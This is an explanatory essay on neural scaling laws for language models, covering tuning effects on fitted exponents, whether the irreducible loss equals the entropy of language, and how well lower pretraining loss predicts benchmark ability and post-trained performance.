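A scaling law depends on how thoroughly researchers search for good training settings, which shouldn't be true of a law of nature. Lourie and colleagues saw no law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each scale, but got an accurate one when they tried 256.

They trace this to the smallest models, which are the hardest to tune. Only 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With four random tries, the chance of at least one such result is about 28% for the small model and 73% for the larger one. With 64 tries, it is over 99% for both.

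Poor tuning can change the slope of the line as well as scatter the points around it. If the smallest models' losses are too high, the curve looks too steep. On the reference curve, a loss 0.1 nats too high at 6 × 10^19 FLOP would raise the exponent measured over the next hundredfold increase in compute from 0.18 to 0.20.

These caveats don't disprove the law. Once Lourie and colleagues had tuned their models properly, they got a reasonable curve with each of six ways of counting parameters. But they warn that extrapolation still compounds small errors.

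### A law that changed with the method

Kaplan and colleagues also had a law for dividing compute between model size and data. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at about the same rate. The difference is huge over a large range:

| For 10,000 times as much compute | Model size grows by | Data grow by |
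|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's rule | 830 times | 12 times |
| The reference formula | 114 times | 88 times |

Kaplan's rule was also a power law, and developers relied on it. According to Lourie and colleagues, it left early large language models, including GPT-3, with too little training data.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in method. Li and colleagues describe a replication in which Porian and colleagues reproduced both results by changing which parameters they counted, how they warmed up and lowered the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), and other training settings. The replication used only 16 training runs, so the exact contribution of each change is uncertain.

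Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in a language model's vocabulary, out of their parameter counts. The table grows in proportion to the model's width, while the rest of the model grows roughly with the square of the width, so the table's share of the parameters falls from more than half in a small model to much less in a large one.

Leaving the embedding table out of the parameter count can make a model seem to grow much faster. When a two-layer model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens is widened from 64 to 2,048, the count without the table grows about 1,000-fold, from 0.1 million to 101 million, while the total including the table grows only about 60-fold, from 3.3 million to 204 million.

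Barkeshli and colleagues tested this on two-layer models. When they included the embedding table in the model size, the best model size and amount of data grew at nearly the same rate, as in the Chinchilla paper. Without it, the exponents were 0.74 for model size, which is very close to Kaplan's value, and 0.39 for data, which is less close. They got this result without changing the learning-rate schedule, but they suspect the schedule matters more in deeper models.

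Both teams found that loss falls smoothly and predictably with scale, but the revision changed the advice on how to allocate compute. That advice turned out to depend on bookkeeping and training choices that a straight line on a chart doesn't show.

### What the word "law" can mean

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for keeping the word "law". Simon and colleagues point out that Kepler, Boyle, Hooke, Ohm and others found laws as patterns in measurements, and that deeper explanations came later. Scaling laws could be at the same early stage. Within a family of architectures, compute, data and model size are enough to predict the final loss of an extremely complicated system, which Simon and colleagues take as a strong hint of a simple explanation. They also admit that nobody yet knows why the loss follows a power law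 or what sets the exponent.

Kepler's third law is a straight line on log-log axes because a planet's orbital period grows as the 1.5th power of its average distance from the Sun. The exponent is the same for every planet, and Newton's theory of gravity explains why it has to be 1.5. The exponents in neural scaling laws, by contrast, differ between models trained on random walks and models trained on web text, and some changes of training method seem to alter them too.

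Hooke's law is a closer match. The force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to how far it stretches. This holds for many springs, but each has its own stiffness, and stretching a spring too far ruins it. Engineers routinely rely on Hooke's law without assuming that it applies to every spring at every length.

A scaling law is the same kind of regularity. Its general shape recurs across many recipes, but its constants are specific to one recipe and it holds only over a limited range. Anyone can find a spring's limit cheaply by breaking a few springs, but the only direct test of a scaling law's limit is to train a larger model. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many powers of ten beyond its data a fitted law can cover.

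## Is the irreducible loss the entropy of language?

The entropy of language is the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect reader. Many papers identify it with E, the irreducible loss in the Chinchilla formula. The mathematics behind this idea is correct, but the fitted value of E, 1.82 nats per token, fails most of the conditions for being that entropy. If it met them, a model with a loss of 1.97 would have almost nothing left to learn from text.

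### Loss is entropy plus the model's error

Suppose a source produces text and gives each possible next token x a probability P(x), which depends on the text so far. A model gives the same token a probability Q(x). The model's average surprise, also known as its cross-entropy, is

loss = −Σ P(x) ln Q(x)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Adding and subtracting Σ P(x) ln P(x) splits the loss in two:

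loss = −Σ P(x) ln P(x) + Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The first term is the entropy of the source, which is the average surprise of a reader who knows the true probabilities. The second is the divergence of the model from the source, which can't be negative. For any positive t, ln t ≤ t − 1, and P and Q each sum to 1, so the negative of the divergence is Σ P ln(Q/P) ≤ Σ (Q − P) = 0. The divergence is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

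Suppose that after "the cat", the source continues with "sat" half the time and with "slept" and "ran" a quarter of the time each. The entropy of the next word is 1.04 nats. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has an average loss of ln 3, or 1.10 nats. Better training could remove at most the extra 0.06, because no model can have an average loss below the entropy.

The Chinchilla formula also has a constant plus terms that shrink, so it is natural to equate the constant with the entropy of language and the rest with the model's error. *Scaling Efficient LLMs* (2024) splits the loss this way and treats the entropy of the language as fixed, so that training reduces only the error. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that the constant, E, "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". *Agentic Large Language Models*, four years later, states the correspondence without the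 "should".

### What would make E the entropy?

The identity holds for any single model, but E is an extrapolated limit for a whole series of models. For it to equal the entropy, four things have to be true:

1. The text comes from a source with definite probabilities. Natural language has no known source of this kind.
2. Models trained with the recipe approach those probabilities as they grow. Nobody has shown this for real text, and it is probably false for very shallow models.
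3. The models can use all of the preceding text. They can't, because the recipe caps the context.
4. The formula has the right shape, and the data come close enough to the limit to determine E. The Chinchilla data stop far short of it.

Even if we grant that a source exists, the fitted constant is a sum of several things:

E = entropy + cost of limited context + error that scale doesn't remove + extrapolation error

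The two terms in the middle can't be negative, but the extrapolation error can have either sign. The fitted floor E can therefore be above or below the entropy of the text, so it doesn't bound the entropy. A measured loss gives an upper bound because, apart from sampling noise, it can't be lower than the entropy.

### Does language have an entropy?

Barkeshli and colleagues argue that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition, because language has no true generating model from which to compute it. A person writes a given text once, in circumstances that never recur, so nobody can count how often other continuations would have followed.

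If the source is defined as a random draw from the training documents, its entropy per token is almost zero. By Hoffmann and colleagues' figures, the main web portion of Chinchilla's data held 604 million documents with an average of about 840 tokens. Choosing one at random has an entropy of ln(604 million), or about 20 nats, which is 0.024 nats per token. A reader who had memorized the whole collection could identify most documents from their opening words and predict the rest perfectly.

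People who talk about the entropy of language usually have in mind the probabilities of text that nobody has written yet. Those probabilities depend on which existing text one starts from and how one generalises from it. Chinchilla's data were 45% web pages, 30% books, 10% further web pages from C4 (a cleaned-up web crawl), 10% news, 4% computer code and 1% Wikipedia. At best, the irreducible loss, E, would be the average entropy of this mix, and changing the proportions would change it.

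Synthetic data can avoid the problem because its entropy can be calculated. In Barkeshli and colleagues' random walks, a step from a node with k equally likely neighbours has an entropy of ln k nats. The nodes in their main graph have 13 neighbours on average, so the entropy is about 2.6 nats per step, however long the context. For these walks, the loss floor is the entropy, so a fitted floor can be checked against a known value.

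Barkeshli and colleagues also trained models on text sampled from small transformers. The source of this text is known, but they consider its entropy infeasible to compute because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. That seems too pessimistic, since the generating transformer gives the exact probability of every token sampled from it. Averaging the negative log of those probabilities over a large sample would give a good estimate of the entropy. Comparing that estimate with the fitted floor would test, with little compute, whether scaling fits recover the entropy of language-like text.

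### Does text keep getting more predictable with longer context?

Hoffmann and colleagues derive their formula for a model that predicts each token from a limited number of preceding tokens. More context can't make the next token less predictable on average, so its entropy falls or stays level as the context grows. The training loss also averages over every position in a sequence, including the first few, where the model has almost no context. Even a perfect predictor would therefore have a loss higher than the entropy of the next token given unlimited context.

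How far the irreducible loss is above the entropy of language depends on how much distant context helps predict the next character. In 1951, Claude Shannon had people guess the next character of English passages. The usually quoted estimate from this experiment is 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character when the guesser has seen about 100 characters (one bit is 0.693 nats). *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that Shannon took his results to mean that the entropy levels off at around that length.

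The engineer Wolfgang Hilberg reanalyzed the same data in 1990 and argued that the uncertainty about the next character falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of characters already seen. If this claim, now known as Hilberg's conjecture, is right, four times as much context would halve the uncertainty, and unlimited context would eliminate it. Language would then have zero entropy per character, and any positive E would come from something else.

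Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, gives a weaker modern version. The total entropy of t tokens is ht plus a term that grows as t^β, with β between 0 and 1. Dividing the growth over individual tokens, the uncertainty about the next one is roughly

h + constant × t^(β−1)

The floor h may be positive or zero. Hilberg put β at 0.5, based on what Dębowski describes as meagre evidence from contexts of up to 100. Later studies compressed corpora of up to billions of tokens and found a β of about 0.8, with little difference between languages or writing systems. Increasing the context 100-fold divides the excess over h by 10 if β is 0.5, but by only 2.5 if β is 0.8.

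However, Scheibner and colleagues point out that a general-purpose compressor has to learn the language as it processes the text, so the fall in its bits per character reflects both learning and the use of context. A trained language model has already learned the language, so they measured the loss per character at different context lengths for four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On C4, the loss was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. The loss fell much more slowly than an extrapolation from short contexts would suggest. This is evidence against Hilberg's original exponent, but it leaves open whether the entropy eventually reaches zero.

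Wikipedia pages also kept getting more predictable, but poems had a higher loss and seemed to reach a real plateau.

Two caveats apply to this result. The measured loss includes the model's own error, which might shrink with longer context even if the entropy stayed level. The training data may also have included some of the test text, in which case a longer extract could help the model recall it. Scheibner and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between genres may reflect the training data. They also tested for long-range structure without a model, by measuring how much knowing one character helps predict another at a given distance. In C4, they found a weak dependence across thousands of characters. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although the dependence could come from a chain of short-range links rather than from distant characters affecting each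 other directly.

Text probably keeps getting more predictable well past the 100 characters of context Shannon tested. Determining whether its entropy per character approaches zero or a small positive floor requires the same kind of extrapolation as estimating E, and data from a finite range of context lengths may never settle the question.

Long-range structure in text also matters for the fit. When Scheibner and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, its predictions from short contexts soon came close to their best, while those from long contexts improved much more slowly. If small training runs mostly miss this structure, a curve fitted to them could overestimate the irreducible loss.

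### Why do published values of E differ?

The estimates differ by nearly a factor of two:

| Estimate | E (nats per token) | Training text | Models and fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | Chinchilla's mix | over 400 runs; the fitting software stopped early |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, and the refit by Barkeshli and colleagues | 1.82 | Chinchilla's mix | 240 of the same runs, recovered from a figure |
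| Barkeshli and colleagues, joint fit | 2.80 | educational web pages | two-layer models with a context of 100 tokens |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, entropy proxy | 3.18 | educational web pages | lowest floor in a set of separate fits to small models |

The gap between 1.69 and 1.82 can't come from a difference in language, because both estimates are based on the same experiments. The gap is about four times the refit's standard error of 0.03. That standard error accounts for the effect of drawing a different sample of runs, but not for the possibility that the formula is wrong.

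The two higher values are for the same kind of text but differ by 0.38 nats. To get 3.18, Barkeshli and colleagues fitted separate curves against model size and data, and used the lowest floor as a rough proxy for the entropy. They did the same for three simplified imitations of the text and got 5.40 when each token depended only on the one before, 4.04 for text from a one-layer transformer, and 3.81 for text from a two-layer transformer. The ordering makes sense, since richer text gives a good reader more clues about what comes next.

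The absolute values of the fitted irreducible loss are less trustworthy. Two-layer models gave almost the same results on text generated by a two-layer transformer as on text generated by a four-layer one, probably because they couldn't exploit the difference. If so, the fitted loss partly reflects the limits of the model being trained, as well as the entropy of the text.

The form of the equation matters too. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) considers the Chinchilla form well supported but treats it as an assumption, and lists several alternatives. *Skaling* (2026) tests one that raises the sum of the two penalties to a further power:

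L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

On one full set of training runs, this formula had about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error when extrapolated to larger models, but its advantage almost disappeared at the farthest points. The two formulas can give different floors, and nobody has done the training runs needed to decide between them.

On the reference curve, the lowest loss within the range of the nine Chinchilla budgets is about 2.22 nats, which is 0.40 nats above the fitted floor. Training a model to within 0.03 nats of the floor would take about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, two million times the largest of those budgets.

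### From nats per token to bits per character

Part of the spread in the table could come from the tokenizers. Suppose a passage of 1,000 characters costs a model 400 nats in total. With 4 characters per token, the loss is 1.6 nats per token, and with 5 characters per token it is 2.0. The model's predictions for the passage as a whole are equally good in both cases. Dividing by characters removes this difference:

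bits per character = nats per token / (0.693 × characters per token)

Scheibner and colleagues found between 3.6 and 4.8 characters per token across nine collections of English text and four tokenizers. Chinchilla's tokenizer isn't among the four, so any ratio for it is an assumption. At 4.6 characters per token, which is typical of their figures for web pages and Wikipedia, the floor of 1.82 nats per token is 0.57 bits per character. Ratios of 3.6 and 4.8 would give 0.73 and 0.55.

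All of these values are near the bottom of Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3. The comparison is too loose to confirm that E is the entropy of English, though people sometimes read it that way. Shannon's guessers saw about 100 characters and chose among 26 letters and a space. Chinchilla had much more context, and its data included capitals, punctuation and computer code. Some of these differences make prediction easier and others make it harder.

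Tokenizers can't explain the highest floors either. At 4.6 characters per token, 2.80 nats is 0.88 bits per character. Tokens would have to average about 7 characters to bring that down to 0.57. The short context and the shallow models are more likely causes.

Converting loss to a per-character value doesn't make different texts comparable. The same model has a higher loss per character on poems than on Wikipedia pages, so a floor from one corpus doesn't apply to another. Subtracting a floor fitted to Chinchilla's data mix from a current model's loss on its own test set is even less meaningful as a measure of the model's distance from perfection.

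### What a wrong floor does to a forecast

The crudest error is to leave E out of the fit. For the six Pythia models, each trained on 300 billion tokens, the fitted exponent nearly halved without this constant. Barkeshli and colleagues expect that the same omission partly explains a much-cited exponent of 0.07 from 2020. Halving an exponent squares the factor by which the parameter count must grow to achieve the same reduction in the size penalty. With the reference formula's exponent of 0.347 for model size, halving the penalty takes 7.4 times as many parameters, and with half that exponent it would take 54 times as many. When comparing two recipes, it therefore helps to check that both fits include the constant, because otherwise one recipe may seem to scale much better only because of the fitting.

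A floor that is slightly off is harder to notice. Take the reference curve and draw a second curve with a floor of 1.69, choosing its other two constants so that the curves meet at both ends of the range of Chinchilla budgets:

| | Floor of 1.817 | Floor of 1.69 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 0.1785 | 0.150 |
| Loss at 6 × 10^18 FLOP | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Loss at 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.51 | 2.53 |
| Loss at 3 × 10^21 FLOP | 2.22 | 2.22 |
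| Loss at 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.97 | 1.93 |
| Compute for a loss of 1.90 | 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Compute for a loss of 1.80 | no amount is enough | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |

Between the first and third budgets, the curves differ by at most 0.017 nats, which is close to the precision of the losses recovered from the Chinchilla figure. The full fit also uses runs with other splits between model size and data, so it has more data to constrain it. But the example shows how a lower floor and a smaller exponent can compensate for each other. Mlodozeniec and Frei mapped this kind of trade-off for a synthetic curve with three constants and found that the acceptable combinations form a long, curved band.

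Outside the range of the data, the two curves differ by a factor of about 15 in the compute needed for a loss of 1.90. If a developer trained a model with the same tokenizer and test text and measured a loss of 1.80, the sensible conclusion would be that the fitted floor of 1.817 was too high, not that language had become more predictable.

Even being off by one standard error (0.03) in E matters more as models improve. At 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the reducible loss on the reference curve is 0.156. Raising or lowering E by 0.03 while holding the total loss fixed changes it to 0.126 or 0.186. After another hundredfold increase in compute, the reducible loss is 0.069, and the same error changes it to 0.039 or 0.099. An analyst using the lower E would then report two and a half times as much room for improvement in the same model as one using the higher E.

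## Does a lower loss mean a more capable model?

We could know exactly how far a model is from perfect prediction and still not know what it can do. People who forecast abilities from a loss curve assume that a lower loss makes a model better at tasks. This assumption holds fairly well when models are trained on the same text, tested on the same tasks in the same format, and given no further training, but it often fails when one of these conditions changes.

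### From compute to a benchmark score

Several steps separate the compute in a training run from the score of the finished product, and each rests on different evidence.

| Step | The claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to loss | More compute lowers the average surprise on text like the training text | a fixed, well-tuned recipe |
| Loss to task loss | A lower loss on general text means less surprise at the correct answers to test questions | what the training text contains |
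| Task loss to score | Less surprise at the correct answers means more questions right | the scoring rule |
| Base model to product | The better model is still better after further training | how the developer trains it further |

The reference curve covers only the first row. Someone who predicts exam results from it is relying on the other three as well.

### Why the average can hide an ability

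The loss gives every token equal weight, but a task may depend on very few of them. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the result of a sum, and a model learns arithmetic. Its loss on those tokens falls from 3 nats to 0.1, so the probability it gives the right number rises from 5% to 90%. The average loss falls by only 0.0029 nats. At 6 × 10^23 FLOP on the reference curve, 11% more compute would lower the loss by the same amount, so on the plot this useful new skill looks like slightly more training. Getting better at predicting less important text, such as cookie notices, could also lower the average by that much.

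In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested whether averaging the loss discards useful information. They trained a small neural network to forecast a language model's benchmark scores from its earlier scores in the same run and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 individual tokens. The training data came from 144 public runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets. Given the first fifth of a new run, the network predicted later scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 points for the usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve of score against average loss.

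That comparison is a little unfair, because the usual method doesn't see the earlier scores. (It did get the true future loss, which no real forecaster has.) A better test is what happens to the network's own errors when it gets less information:

| Error in percentage points | Earlier scores only | With average probability | With token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 0.92 | 1.79 | 0.51 |
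| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 2.11 | 2.08 | 2.02 |

The individual probabilities nearly halve the error on HellaSwag but hardly help on MMLU. Surprisingly, adding the average loss (middle column) made the forecasts worse than leaving it out on eight of the ten main benchmarks. The tests included model families trained on other data, and the link the network had learned between average loss and score may not have applied to them.

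### How many tasks improve predictably?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models on several well-known collections of text. In the best case, a task score follows a formula such as

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

so that plotting the score against e^(c × loss) gives a straight line, which a forecaster can extend. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, came close to this. Lourie and his coauthors sorted the tasks into six groups:

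| Behaviour | What happens to the score as models improve |
|---|---|
| Predictable | it follows a straight line after a simple transformation |
| Inverse | it gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | it changes direction along the way |
| Noisy | it improves, with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | it shows no clear relation to the loss |
| Breakthrough | it stays flat and then climbs steeply |

The 39% is the share of tasks on which scores improve regularly enough to extrapolate, but it is easy to misread as the share on which a lower loss helps at all. Scores on noisy and breakthrough tasks also improve. Only the inverse, nonmonotonic and trendless groups are evidence against the idea that lower loss means greater ability.

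The choice of validation text (the unseen text used to measure the loss) can also change the answer. Researchers who compare models trained on different data have to pick some common text, and no choice is obviously right. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, the cleaned-up web crawl, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mix:

| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on 100 programming languages |
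|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | no difference at equal loss | C4 models score better at equal loss |
| CoQA (questions about a conversation) | RedPajama models score better at equal loss | C4 models score better at equal loss |

On CoQA, the ranking reverses although the models and the test stay the same. This is probably because RedPajama contains computer code. Training on code lowers the loss on programming languages without helping conversation as much, so a RedPajama model reaches a given loss on code while it is still fairly weak at everything else.

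Trends can change even when the training text and the validation text stay the same. Ten of the tasks also appear in a study by Magnusson and colleagues, and Lourie and colleagues evaluated 200 of that study's checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in training) on C4. They show three tasks where the two studies' results differ. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, change direction in the Gadre data but follow a clean law in the Magnusson data. The studies used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. MMLU scores rise in both, but with a different shape and different amounts of noise. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, shows a trend in the Gadre data but not in the Magnusson data, where the models cover too narrow a range of losses to reveal it.

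The BoolQ case suggests that some of the 28 irregular tasks might look regular with more or better models. Lourie and his coauthors likewise say that downstream laws are unreliable under current practice and that better measurement may fix part of the problem. Their data also come from just two projects, so 39% shouldn't be taken as a general rate. A forecaster still has to check each task before extrapolating its trend.

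### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

Researchers have disagreed about how to interpret the breakthrough tasks. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that small models score near chance on some tasks, while models above a certain size do well. They called these abilities "emergent". In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the choice of metric can produce the jump, and that a more gradual metric can remove it.

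Under exact-match scoring, a ten-token answer gets a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Going from 50% to 80% accuracy per token is a big improvement, but a benchmark with a few hundred questions would barely show the start of it. From 80% to 95%, the model seems to improve suddenly, even though its per-token accuracy has risen gradually.

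If p is also the probability the model gives the correct token, its loss on that token is 0.223 nats at 80%, 0.105 at 90% and 0.051 at 95%. If this loss fell toward zero with the exponent of the reference curve, going from 80% to 90% would take 67 times as much compute and raise the score from 11% to 35%. Going from 90% to 95% would take a further 56 times as much compute and raise the score to 60%.

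Real errors aren't independent, since one wrong token often leads to more errors later in the answer. A wrong token in a name may also matter less than one in a number. For someone who needs a program to run, exact match is the right metric and the jump is real, because the program goes from useless to useful. The smooth metric gives an earlier warning, but an imprecise one. If a forecaster predicts 90% per token and the truth is anywhere from 88% to 92%, the exact-match score could be anywhere from 28% to 43%.

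A lower loss also doesn't always raise a model's score on a multiple-choice test, because the model has to give the right answer a higher probability than any wrong one. For example, a model might give the right answer a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one 0.3. If more training raises these to 0.3 and 0.4, its loss on the right answer falls from 1.61 to 1.20 nats, but it still picks a wrong answer.

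After 2023, many researchers began to plot scores against loss instead of model size, because models of different sizes that reach the same loss tend to get similar scores. Others measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer instead of scoring its answers. Lourie and colleagues recount that changing the metric smooths out some of the jumps in scores, but Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that others remain "stubbornly emergent". Nobody can yet predict which tasks will show these jumps.

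### Equal loss, same training text

The best evidence that loss does track ability comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints and changed one part of the recipe at a time: the training text, the tokenizer, the architecture, the model size, the length of context and the optimiser settings. For each recipe, they plotted the task loss (the surprise at the correct answers) against the loss on general text. The curves fit the formula

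task loss = E_task + K × (loss − E)^κ

where E is the irreducible loss on general text and E_task is the irreducible loss on the task. If the reducible loss shrinks with compute as C^(−0.1785), the reducible task loss shrinks as C^(−0.1785κ). A model that has never seen any code will have a high floor on programming tasks, however large it is.

Changing the training text moved the curve a lot. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture moved it a little, and the other changes hardly moved it. The table compares two very different architectures, each with about 420 million parameters, after training on about 8 billion tokens. Llama is a transformer, the standard design. Mamba replaces the transformer's attention to earlier tokens with a running summary of them.

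| Training text | Model | Loss on that kind of text | HellaSwag task loss | MMLU task loss | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| The Pile (a broad mix) | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| | Llama | 2.75 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
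| | Llama | 3.17 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 4.78 |

Within each pair, the two models have the same loss and nearly the same average task loss. Between pairs, loss is a poor guide to ability, and the models' ranking depends on the benchmark. The Pile models have the lowest loss on their own kind of text but do much worse on MMLU than the FineWeb-Edu models. The C4 models have the highest loss but do best on HellaSwag.

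The models within each pair match less closely on some tasks. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the FineWeb-Edu models differ in task loss by 0.46 nats at identical loss. Task loss also doesn't measure accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a harder version of the same test, the Mamba model's task loss followed the formula closely, but the model never beat random guessing.

In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) studied what a developer can do when fresh text runs out. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on the same documents repeatedly, or on up to 16 machine-written paraphrases of each document. When they plotted average benchmark accuracy against validation loss, all the runs fell on one curve, whatever mixture of fresh, repeated and paraphrased text had produced them. This happened even though the paraphrasing turned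 articles into questions, tables and maths exercises, which could easily have taught the models something different. For hard benchmarks such as GSM-8K (school maths problems), where small models score almost nothing, they measured how improbable the correct answer was under each model and again got a single curve.

This is good evidence, but averaging over several benchmarks hides irregularities in individual results, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds for models a thousand times larger.

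These results don't contradict the 39%. Lourie, Hu and Cho asked whether the curve of score against loss has a shape that a forecaster can extend, whereas Mayilvahanan and colleagues asked whether different recipes share the same curve. A curve can be jagged, flat or U-shaped and still be the same for every recipe. Two models with equal loss may then get equal scores on a task, with both doing worse than a smaller model.

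The findings are consistent if loss tracks benchmark scores only when the pretraining data stay fixed. In a 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues base a research method on this condition. They trained two versions of a transformer with the normalisation steps in different places, and on several easy tasks the scores of both versions followed the same trend against loss. A researcher who only wants to improve an architecture can therefore compare losses, even without knowing which abilities a lower loss will bring. This doesn't work for improving the training data, because changing the data changes how loss relates to scores. The flipped ranking on CoQA is therefore expected, since the two groups of models were trained on different text. The disagreement on CommonsenseQA implies that the test format must stay fixed too.

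Two papers from 2026 show that loss does not fully capture capability even when the data are fixed, although Lourie and colleagues conclude that it does.

### Lower loss, worse results

Weight decay is a training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each step. Developers often leave it at 0.1. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained five groups of models that were identical except for this setting. They then fine-tuned each model, meaning that they trained it a bit more on examples of a particular task, and tested it on that task. The table gives the best setting for each purpose, averaging over six reasoning tasks for the last column:

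| Model | Tokens per parameter | Weight decay with the lowest loss | Weight decay with the best result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, a developer who picked the model with the lowest loss would have picked the wrong one. The last row is the clearest case. The model trained with a weight decay of 0.1 reached a loss of 2.6088. The models trained with 0.3 and 1.0 had higher losses, 2.6208 and 2.7064, but did noticeably better after fine-tuning. On the reference curve, the gap between 2.6088 and 2.7064 corresponds to using about half the compute, although that curve comes from different data.

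Han and colleagues found that models trained with more weight decay store information in a form that a simple classifier can extract more easily, have simpler attention patterns and overfit their training text less. Any of these differences might explain why the models are easier to retrain, but the evidence that any of them is a cause is weak.

The finding is more compatible with the earlier ones than it seems. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried only weight decays of 0.033 and 0.1 and didn't fine-tune, while Qin and colleagues tried values up to 1.6 but kept only the one with the lowest loss, so neither team would have seen the trade-off. Lower loss also tended to go with better results in Han's experiments, which had at most ten models per group. Han and coauthors expect that a large enough advantage in loss could outweigh the effect in very large models.

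The other counterexample compares shapes. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, trained two models with 3 billion parameters on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 512 narrow layers and one with 128 wide ones. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss. The scores were:

| Benchmark | Deep model (higher loss) | Wide model (lower loss) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-8K | 38.1 | 35.3 |
| MMLU | 52.9 | 51.5 |
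| HumanEval (programming) | 17.7 | 16.5 |
| HellaSwag | 64.9 | 65.9 |
| LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) | 67.0 | 68.3 |
| Average of 14 benchmarks | 52.3 | 52.2 |

Chen and Wei read this as a sign that depth helps with complex reasoning. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. The wide model scored higher on eight of the 14 benchmarks, and each result comes from a single training run. The gap on HumanEval is two of 164 problems. GSM-8K has about 1,300 questions, so the sampling error on the difference is nearly 2 points, and the gap is only 2.8 points.

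The tie in the average scores is harder to dismiss. The wide model had a clearly lower loss but no higher average. It did better on HellaSwag and LAMBADA, which fits with its lower loss because those tests most resemble predicting the next word. In a second example from the same paper, a standard model had a slightly lower training loss than a redesigned one at a low learning rate, but a lower average score (49.5 against 50.5).

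### What post-training changes

So far, "model" has mostly meant a base model, which has only learned to continue text. The models people use have also gone through post-training, in which developers train a base model further on example answers, human preferences and its own successful attempts at tasks. Scaling-law plots normally show the loss of base models before any post-training.

Post-training can raise benchmark scores more than a large increase in pretraining compute does. When Chen and Wei fine-tuned a standard 512-layer model on example instructions, its GSM-8K score rose from 51.0 to 58.7. In another set of runs, doubling the layers to 1,024, which roughly doubles the compute, raised the GSM-8K score by only 4.2 points. Fine-tuning barely changed the MMLU score, which rose from 59.5 to 60.0. Someone who knew only the base model's loss couldn't have predicted either fine-tuned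 score.

Pretraining loss is an unreliable way to compare finished products, because two developers can start from base models with the same loss, post-train them differently and end up with products of very different ability. Measuring the finished products' loss on web text doesn't solve this, because post-training teaches a model to write answers instead of imitating web pages. Its loss on web text can rise while it gets better at the tasks its users care about.

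Giving both models the same post-training isn't a complete fix either. When Han and colleagues did this, the model with the higher loss sometimes performed better. The only safe comparison is to test the models after post-training. If they come from different developers, this means comparing scores across recipes, which has its own problems.

### Whose judgement does the metric reflect?

Using benchmarks to measure capability is also open to challenge. Diaz and Madaio (2024) argue in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* that the metrics behind scaling laws may not match how different groups of people judge a model's output. As datasets grow and more people use the models, more communities are affected, and their values are more likely to conflict or be left out of the metric. A model's score on the plot could then improve without the model getting better for everyone.

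The overall loss can fall even when the loss on some of the text rises. If 95% of the validation text is in standard English and 5% is in a dialect, the loss could fall by 0.10 nats on the standard English and rise by 0.20 nats on the dialect. The overall loss would still fall by 0.085 nats, and the plot would show steady progress.

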